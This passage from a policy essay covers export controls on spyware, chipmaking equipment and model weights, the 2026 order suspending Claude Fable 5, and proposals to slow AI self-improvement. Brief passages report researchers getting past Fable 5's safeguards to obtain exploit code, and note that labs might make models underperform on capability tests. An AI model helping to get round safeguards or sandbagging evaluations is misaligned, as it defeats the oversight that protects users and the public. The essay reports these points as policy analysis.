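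For the 2021 rule, the bureau expected 170 additional licence applications a year. It allowed about half an hour for each and estimated the total cost of the paperwork at $2,520, or roughly $15 per application. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody offered a better figure. The estimate covers filling in the form but not deciding whether a form is necessary, which probably costs more under such a complicated rule. The estimate is also only a forecast, and Korzak complains that nobody systematically collects figures on applications, approvals and refusals under these controls.

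The bureau received only 12 comments on the 2021 rule. This suggests that the changes had dealt with the most serious objections, although some critics may have lost interest after six years.

It is much less clear that the controls have reduced the trade in spyware. EU countries refused 67 licences for exports of cyber-surveillance tools in 2020 and 2021, according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies the arms trade. Those refusals probably stopped or delayed some sales. But SIPRI mentions reports that some governments approved exports to countries likely to use the tools for abuses. A customer whose supplier can't get a licence may also be able to buy from another country.

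Israel is the most important of these other suppliers. It isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Korzak describes Israel's controls on intrusion software as less strict than the 2013 entries. Companies can also move their offices to avoid a strict government. In 2021, journalists reported that several EU countries had apparently used Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group. Europe's export controls couldn't prevent this because they don't restrict what European governments buy.

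More than 80 countries have used commercial intrusion tools, according to Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall*. In 2024 France and Britain, whose proposals led to the 2013 entries, began a new international effort, the Pall Mall Process. It produced a code of practice in April 2025, which 25 countries have signed. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026) points out that the code is voluntary. The 2017 changes could hardly have reduced the trade by themselves, because all three narrowed the entries, though the American rule did bring a large exporter under the revised controls.

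Suppliers can now run spyware on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so the customer never downloads the program. Export rules are hard to apply to this arrangement. WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025) reports SIPRI's finding that governments disagree about how export controls apply to such services. The same question arises with AI assistants, because foreign users receive the answers but not the model.

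## Controls on chipmaking equipment, model weights and engineers' help

Most US limits on foreign AI development apply to hardware. Developers train large models on specialised chips, and factories make those chips with machines that deposit, etch and print extremely thin layers. The makers of these machines buy lenses, lasers and pumps from other companies. In the Federal Register (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described advanced chips and the equipment to make them as critical for developing AI and weapons of mass destruction.

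A government can restrict any link in this chain, and the earlier links are in some ways easier to control. A smuggler can hide a few dozen chips in a suitcase, but a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, can fill a room, comes from one of a handful of companies and needs regular maintenance. However, the machine may also make chips for cars and hospital scanners, so restricting it affects many people who have nothing to do with AI. Restrictions also work slowly, because factories keep the machines they already have.

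In October 2022 BIS required licences to send China advanced AI chips, machines for making advanced chips, and items for building such machines or their parts there. It also limited the work US persons could do, which ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* calls a "new immense restriction on US person activities". BIS strengthened these rules in October 2023 and again around the end of 2024. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the second update included the first restrictions on AI models' weights (their parameters).

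### Americans who help Chinese chip plants

Export controls usually apply to goods. US officials can control American machines and some foreign machines that depend on American technology, but not other foreign machines. The rule on US persons instead applies to those who ship or repair the machines. US persons include citizens, permanent residents and American companies.

BIS built this rule on an older ban on helping with weapons. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires Americans to get a licence to "support" certain foreign work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons. Support includes any contract, service or job that the person knows may assist such work. BIS can also require a licence for other activities by announcing that they "could involve" such support, as it did in October 2022 for advanced chip plants in China. An American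 engineer who repairs an etching machine at such a plant in Shanghai may therefore need a licence under a rule about weapons of mass destruction, even if the plant makes chips for phones.

*Prohibited US Person Activities* (Georgi, Hassoun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the original thresholds for treating a chip plant as advanced. A plant qualified if it made logic chips, such as processors, at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below or with non-planar transistors, which rise from the silicon like fins. It also qualified if it made flash memory with at least 128 layers, or working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below. The nanometre figure for logic chips is an awkward measure because it now names a manufacturing generation and doesn't match the size of any particular part. The test for non-planar transistors is better because an analyst can cut a chip open and check for them.

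"Support" was harder to define. The announcement covered shipping items to a plant, servicing them and "facilitating" shipments, which could include an accountant who prepares an invoice. BIS then issued guidance, quoted in the National Law Review, that excluded clerical work and anything not directly related to providing or servicing specific items for advanced plants. The current rule requires a licence for people who authorise a shipment, deliver the item or service it, which includes a manager who approves a sale but not a clerk who books the freight.

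The US rules in force in August 2026 can restrict an American engineer from repairing an etching machine in China even if the machine itself is outside US control. Whether they do depends on the plant and on the engineer's employer.

| Engineer's employer | What the Chinese-owned plant makes | Does the engineer need a licence under this rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's owner | 14-nanometre processors | Yes |
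| The plant's owner | 14-nanometre and older 28-nanometre chips, with this machine used only for the older ones | Yes |
| The plant's owner | Only 28-nanometre chips | No |
| The plant's owner | Chips of a generation the engineer can't determine | Yes, if the machine matches an entry on the control list |
| A Japanese toolmaker | 14-nanometre processors | No |

Plants that make both advanced and older chips are the hardest case. The rule covers items for making any chips at a "facility" where advanced production occurs, so it restricts the repair of even a machine that has never been used on advanced chips. Many machines can work on either kind, and the owner could move a repaired one to the advanced line after the engineer leaves, so the restriction is less excessive than it seems. The owner may be able to avoid restrictions on older-chip work by doing it in a separate facility. A similar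 rule for AI would restrict any help given to a laboratory that trains both a frontier model and a small translation model, even if the help concerned only the translation model.

BIS amended the rule repeatedly up to January 2025. The original covered advanced plants in China, while the current version covers only those of companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS also exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or many friendly countries, and excluded assembly, testing and packaging that don't change a chip's technology level. The part of the rule that covers listed equipment regardless of the buyer once included one narrow category of lithography machine and now includes several.

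These changes made the rule easier to follow, but they also turned a rule about support back into one mostly about machines. Officials can usually establish whether someone delivered or repaired a machine. They would find it harder to classify an American manager's advice to a Chinese plant on reducing defects, which might count as a transfer of technology or as ordinary management. Most of the help that AI assistants provide is intangible, like this advice.

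### What China can make

The controls have not kept China below the 2022 thresholds. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that analysts identified as a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. SMIC didn't have the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and had apparently printed each layer in several passes on older machines instead. This method is slower and wastes more chips, so the phone is weak evidence of how many AI chips China could make at a reasonable cost.

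China is also trying to build the chipmaking machines it can't buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former engineers from the Dutch toolmaker ASML, had completed a prototype that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. If the report is right, the engineers' experience helped, which supports the view of the Pentagon's advisers in the 1970s that know-how matters more than products. But a prototype is still a long way from a machine that runs reliably in a factory.

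Chinese demand for American chips was apparently still strong at the end of 2026. When it announced a new rule that November, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls. Chinese companies would have less reason to rent American chips abroad if they could get enough good ones at home. The controls may therefore have made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China without preventing Chinese companies from training capable models.

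### Controls on weights and training

In January 2025 BIS tried to control AI models more directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule added model weights to the control list if the developer kept them private and had trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS considered computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

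A model with 500 billion parameters reaches this limit after training on about 33 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The small open model ZGCM-1 needed about one five-hundredth as much computation. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it is easy to predict whether the limit will apply. But the limit doesn't cover people who remove the safeguards from a free model, and a developer could avoid it by publishing the weights, which would make them available even to the countries the rule was meant to exclude.

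BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* mostly restricted sending finished models abroad, but it also touched on help with building them. Its list of warning signs for exporters included providing computing services to help certain foreign companies train a model whose weights would be on the control list.

The rule never operated in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded a year later that the rule was still legally in effect because the department hadn't taken the steps needed to rescind it, although many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. BIS formally removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim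 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, the bureau published a statement that comes closer to restricting help with AI development. BIS (2025) warned that Americans may need a licence for any "contract, service, or employment" that may assist in training AI models for companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies when the American knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

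Suppose a Chinese company hires an American consultant to fix a script that freezes while saving a model spread over 64 chips. The job probably needs a licence if the consultant knows the model will sort intercepted messages for China's military intelligence service, but probably not if the model will answer shoppers' questions. The statement sets no minimum amount of computation, so even fine-tuning a small model can be covered. A rule that depends on the model's known use fits the risk much better than a ban on helping with all infrastructure for training across many chips.

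The rule's weakness is that it depends on what the consultant knows. BIS says people may not "self-blind", or deliberately avoid learning the truth, but a careful customer can keep the consultant from noticing anything suspicious. The wording is also somewhat unclear. The introduction to the list of restricted activities refers to knowledge of a weapons or intelligence use, while the item about support mentions only knowledge that the work may assist training for a company from one of the listed countries. Together they seem to require both kinds of knowledge, but a cautious company might refuse all such work. The statement isn't a regulation, but Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* argues that it means officials expect companies to find out more about their customers.

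An American AI company is also a US person, and answering a customer's questions is arguably a service. It would rarely know enough about a request to need a licence. But if officials took a strict view of self-blinding (deliberately avoiding such knowledge), the company might have to investigate customers who seem to be training models for a Chinese company.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies from China or the other listed countries. BIS had maintained since 2009 that remote computing was not itself an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule therefore mainly restricts the supply of chips, though data centres already providing this computing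 must get a licence within 90 days to continue.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take about eight days to pretrain ZGCM-1 and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. They could fine-tune ZGCM-1 on 100 million tokens in under a minute. The limit should therefore make it difficult to train a frontier model at a single data centre without a licence, but it would hardly affect someone removing the safeguards from an existing model.

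### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

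The order was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The department was worried about cyberattacks, and the order was unrelated to Anthropic's own limits on help with AI development. But a government could try to use the same power to restrict access to models that help build other models.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic described the flaws as minor and said that the government had provided only verbal evidence (*Statement on the US government directive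 to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a particular company it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order also covered people and organisations elsewhere, such as a Canadian accountant and a French hospital.

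It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on a model's weights, particular dangerous answers and all access. Weights are the clearest case, but Fable's users never receive them. An answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information necessary for developing something on the control list, but that would justify restricting only those answers. The order restricted all access, despite BIS's earlier opinions that remote use of software is not an export.

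The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access amounts to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to a model a deemed export. An American company with employees in Canada made a related argument when it sued on 23 June.

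The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the power to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

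Anthropic also added a new cybersecurity classifier to Fable 5, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It promised to let the government test powerful models and their safeguards earlier. These are sensible measures, but the company agreed to them while its main product was offline. Kessler told Congress that other developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the government's supposedly voluntary process for new models.

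The shutdown also affected people who defend computer systems. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that the makers of Firefox had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 flaws, which they then fixed. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, suspected that the administration had wanted to block Americans too and had used export controls because they were the available legal tool. That would explain the order's broad wording, but hasty drafting could also explain it.

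### Whether other models made the order pointless

Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same work. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could reproduce the code that exploited one of those flaws.

This is an argument about marginal effect, meaning how much more people can do with a model than without it. If a group of hackers finds ten flaws a week with Fable and would find the same ten with GPT-5.5, they will still find them after Fable is withdrawn. The argument is especially strong here because one of the models is Chinese, and the letter relied partly on the danger from military intelligence services in countries such as China. BIS accepts similar reasoning in its rule on chip plants. It normally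 presumes it will refuse a licence, but it considers an application individually if an item outside the rule performs the same function.

Still, showing that another model can do a task doesn't show that it does the task equally well. Suppose Fable finds a flaw in nine attempts out of ten and a weaker model finds it in one out of ten. The weaker model then needs ten attempts on average, while Fable needs about one. For someone searching thousands of programs, that could make a large difference in time and cost. Anthropic didn't give success rates when it announced its results.

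The results also don't show how much more the technique could have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique worked only on a borderline task, one its safeguards block as a precaution, and revealed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. If so, the order was out of proportion to the danger. But the performance of weaker models on easy tasks can't show whether Anthropic is right. That would require testing the technique on harder tasks.

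Every developer can also make the same argument. If three models can find the same flaw, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though withdrawing all three might. The US government could have ordered Anthropic and OpenAI to act together, but it couldn't have made Moonshot withdraw Kimi. Foreign availability therefore weakens the case for a joint restriction too, at least until Fable can do something the foreign models can't.

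Anthropic's solution is open to the same objection. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found capable of identifying the flaws and writing the demonstration. Unless Opus's safeguards stop the request, the user may get the same result from Opus. Anthropic's limits on frontier LLM development have the same weakness, because Claude's apps also pass those requests to an Opus model.

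## Proposals to limit AI research by law or treaty

Governments have so far restricted chips, machines and access to particular models more than research on AI itself. Several proposals would restrict the research directly. They differ mainly in what they define and who would have to apply the definition.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of general AI. The halt might last decades, but people could keep using existing models.

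### Limits on computation

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors can hardly test for that, especially before a model exists. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so they limit computation instead.

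| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The general ban starts at a threshold of one hundredth of the limit in the rescinded US control on model weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model exceeded that threshold. The small open model ZGCM-1 would fall in the middle band, so its builders would need permission from both governments. Officials could make exceptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medicine.

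Developers wouldn't have to report most fine-tuning, including fine-tuning that removes the safeguards from a free model. Fine-tuning ZGCM-1 on 100 million tokens takes about 1/2,500 of the computation that a developer has to report. But the treaty is meant to stop AI from becoming more capable, and removing safeguards doesn't make a model more capable.

Enforcing these limits requires monitoring chips. The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Few individuals own that many, but universities do. If the student whose script freezes on 64 chips were using H100s, the project would reach 10²² operations in less than two days of training. A thesis experiment lasting a few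 days could therefore need approval from the US and Chinese governments.

### New methods and known ones

Limits on computation weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. The draft therefore restricts research as well as computation.

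The restricted research covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored facilities or get around the thresholds, and better designs and manufacturing methods for AI chips. An office within the coalition would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit. Countries could not assist prohibited research, even by teaching or publishing it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

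These rules concern new methods, which makes them usefully narrower than Anthropic's limits on Fable. Saving a model correctly across 64 chips is a known technique, so an assistant could explain it to all four people who might send the frozen script. Training runs above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list, which would give inspectors a fairly concrete test. They could compare the code with the list, and an unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

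Deciding which new methods to restrict is harder. The draft covers improvements that would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computation it needs. Hardly anyone would call a discovery that makes training 10 percent cheaper dramatic, but ten such discoveries, if they work together, cut the cost to about 35 percent of the original, which is roughly a year of progress at the usual rate. If officials judge each discovery alone, they will allow all ten, but if they consider what each might add up to, they will restrict most research on training.

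The exemption for applications doesn't remove the difficulty, because a hospital's researchers might invent a method for reading scans that also speeds up the training of language models. Safety research can also advance AI more generally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers supply the reward, came partly from research on making AI do what people want, and it made chatbots far more useful. The draft would exempt safety research unless it materially advanced AI, but researchers often won't know whether it does until they have done the work.

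### Checking on researchers

Scher and colleagues think governments could track the people most important to frontier AI development. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to this work. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, monitor where they worked next, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would offer whistleblowers asylum. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice if they were developing a different kind of AI.

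The draft is also becoming outdated. It lets people keep using existing models partly because those of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence by themselves. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, a treaty would also have to control what people used models for, and that monitoring this might become impossible. AI companies' reports from 2026 suggest that such automation is close or has already begun. Officials can interview a scientist and check who employs them, but if an AI agent invents a training method in a private data centre, officials would have to find it in the logs.

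### What American law would allow

Countries would need domestic laws to carry out such a treaty. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that in the United States the authority must come from Congress. In 2024, American courts stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to specify fairly precisely what an agency may restrict. But the paper argues that the agency must also be able to act fast, and a precise statute could be out of date within a year.

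Some proposals cite the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent. The 1946 version restricted all data on making or using atomic weapons from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it, unless officials released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". An agency with similar powers over AI wouldn't have to predict each dangerous discovery, because new work in a listed field would be secret by default.

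The precedent is an imperfect fit for AI because in 1946 the US government employed many of the people who understood atomic weapons and held most of their results. AI companies and universities have already published much of what a frontier developer needs, and a law can't make it secret again. Export controls also have the opposite default, exempting fundamental research meant for publication.

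Free speech is a bigger obstacle. Mark and Scher call the classification of AI research "a classic prior restraint", meaning that the government forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether information can be born secret.

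The government would probably have a weaker case against most AI papers than it had against that article. A paper that makes training 10 percent cheaper harms nobody until other people use the method to build a model and somebody misuses it. Because the harm depends on these later choices, the government would find it hard to show a court that publication must be stopped.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, Congress could restrict training more easily than it could restrict what developers explain to each other. They also think the amendment probably protects a language model's text as a tool that people use, though not necessarily as the model's own speech. A law that made Claude refuse questions about training might therefore infringe the rights of users who ask them. Anthropic's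 own refusals don't raise this problem, because the First Amendment binds the government and not private companies.

A separate objection is that a ban on research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence is vague. The constitutional guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and this wording would make that difficult. A limit of 10²⁴ operations gives much clearer notice. The draft treaty's research office could help by answering questions about which research is banned, but the head of the coalition's technical body could also change the boundary immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk, so a researcher might start a legal project in March and have to stop in April.

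### A wait before new models help with research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a general pause but proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule would not restrict research topics or publications.

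AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. Amodei considers this unremarkable, but thinks it would be dangerous to let a model build its successor without human understanding. It is very hard to say where between these two the danger begins. The waiting period partly avoids the question, because it would bar a new model from all of this work until the wait was over and let older models continue doing it.

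The rule's effect then depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable. A new model could be compared with the developer's previous model or with the best model from any developer. If capability is measured by a benchmark score, a model might gain ten points in mathematics and none in the research skills the rule is meant to cover. A company could also release a series of small improvements, none of them significant, and end up just as far ahead. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait, not the last one released.

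It is also unclear when the wait begins. Developers save a model many times during training, and an unfinished version may already be better than any of their other models. If the wait begins when training ends, the rule needs to cover those unfinished versions too.

"Helps build" raises a different set of problems.

| Use of a new model during the wait | Would the rule forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Writing code to train the next frontier model | Yes |
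| Grading that model's answers during reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Repairing the payroll software | No |
| Repairing computers that both serve customers and train models | Unclear |
| Testing how easily people can get the next model to drop its refusals | Probably not, unless the results also make it more capable |
| Helping a customer build a rival frontier model | Apparently yes under the proposed law, but no under Anthropic's own promise |

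The cases in the first five rows are manageable because the developer knows what its own projects are for. If an Anthropic engineer has a frozen training script for the next Claude, its purpose is already known, and the engineer can ask an older model for help. Amodei also wants laws requiring frontier companies to give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and those evaluators could check the company's records. The last row involves a customer, which again raises all the difficulties of having a classifier infer a stranger's purpose from a request.

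Anthropic has started by promising to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for its own research on capabilities. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

If a laboratory has to wait before using a new model for research, the time it loses depends on how much the model would speed up its work. Suppose the model would let it work 20 percent faster. In a 75-day wait, the laboratory does with the old model what would have taken 62.5 days with the new one, so it loses 12.5 days. If the new model would have doubled its speed, it loses 37.5 days. A wait therefore delays research only a little when models improve gradually and more when one makes a big jump, which seems sensible.

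In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate the effect over several generations of AI models. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even assuming, generously, that it applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to them throughout. The pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue during the pause. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. He welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait.

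The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because work with older models would continue. That is little time to solve a safety problem that has resisted years of research, though it could be enough to test a new model properly before relying on it.

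### Who would gain from a slowdown

Many employees of AI companies support some kind of limit. More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" by 29 July, the day after it was published (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The signatories include Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

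The letter calls for tools but doesn't define what anyone should restrict, which probably made it easier to sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the idea, but only for "some point in the future" when progress may have become too fast.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies want the government involved. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Countries face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

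Critics suspect that leading companies want rules because the rules would protect them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. This objection is stronger for some rules than for others. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford risk assessments and outside evaluators, but the expense might put a start-up out of business. The draft treaty would let companies keep selling models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations but stop anyone from training a new one, so a newcomer could never build an equivalent from scratch. However, the incumbents couldn't improve their own models much either, so they seem unlikely to want the treaty.

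The waiting period is harder to attack on these grounds, at least if it applies only to models that advance the frontier, because it would then restrict the leaders most. A company two years behind could carry on as before. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that only wanted protection from its rivals would have little reason to ask for either.

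### Measuring how much research AI does

Some limits would apply only after AI had become dangerously good at AI research. Companies already define this point in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out what they will do as models become more dangerous. One approach is to ask whether a model could replace staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic applied this in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Its models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, in which one changed answer would move the result by about six percentage points.

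Other definitions are based on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the pace. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, one sign of the most serious level was developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Speed is closer to what people are worried about, but nobody can observe how fast a company would have progressed without AI.

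The available figures for 2026 conflict. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In October, METR estimated roughly a doubling, with a very wide range. The same month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. By the end of November, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's gains.

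Google's two statements may both be true. A company can use AI to improve its models and still see their abilities rise at the usual rate, because further progress may be getting harder and might have slowed without AI. An agency deciding whether Google had crossed a legal threshold could defend either answer.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a different kind of measure, the share of the work that AI performs. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for both estimates.

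The share of research that AI leads can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74 percent of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. METR's estimate of a doubling would then require people to be working much faster on the other 74 percent as well. But if Claude mostly led experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its 26 percent might hardly have sped up anything. A law that restricted companies once AI led, say, half of their research would also be easy to evade, because companies could have a person formally approve each plan and call the work human-led.

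These figures also come largely from inside the companies. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. That is a good argument for giving outside evaluators access to internal records, but the company's competitors and the public would struggle to check compliance with a rule based on those records.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can count chips without deciding who led an experiment or how fast it would have gone otherwise. Research and serving customers can use the same chips, so companies would still have to separate the two, but Anthropic already proposes to publish how it divides its computing between uses. A cap on all research would also be harder to avoid than a limit on one model. When OpenAI cut the chips for reinforcement learning on its strongest models in August, increases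 for other models offset most of the cut.

### Taking the best model away from its maker

The day after Fable 5's release, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai suggested almost the opposite of Anthropic's policy. He proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). He claimed that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", and that the rule would prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement himself, but he argued that a company that does, and has the best model, should restrict itself first.

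A laboratory in second place can also advance the frontier, so the claim about the frontier is wrong. Suppose laboratory A has the best model and B is a few months behind. A has to stop using its model for frontier research, but B can use A's model to debug training code and run experiments. When B releases a better model, the frontier has advanced. B then has to stop using its new model for frontier research, but A can use it to overtake B. The lead might change hands more often while the frontier kept advancing, perhaps faster than if only A had used its model.

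A could also continue with its own older models or rent B's. It would lose only the difference between the best model and the second best, which may be small when the leaders are close. The rule would slow A most if A were far ahead. In that case it would also achieve Howard's aim of preventing A from using its lead to get further ahead.

Evaluators could fairly easily check whether one company was following a limit on using AI for AI research by inspecting its records. Deciding which company the limit applied to would be harder. If only released models counted, a company could avoid the limit by keeping its best model secret and using it for research. Counting unreleased models too would mean somebody had to test them all, and laboratories would have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests.

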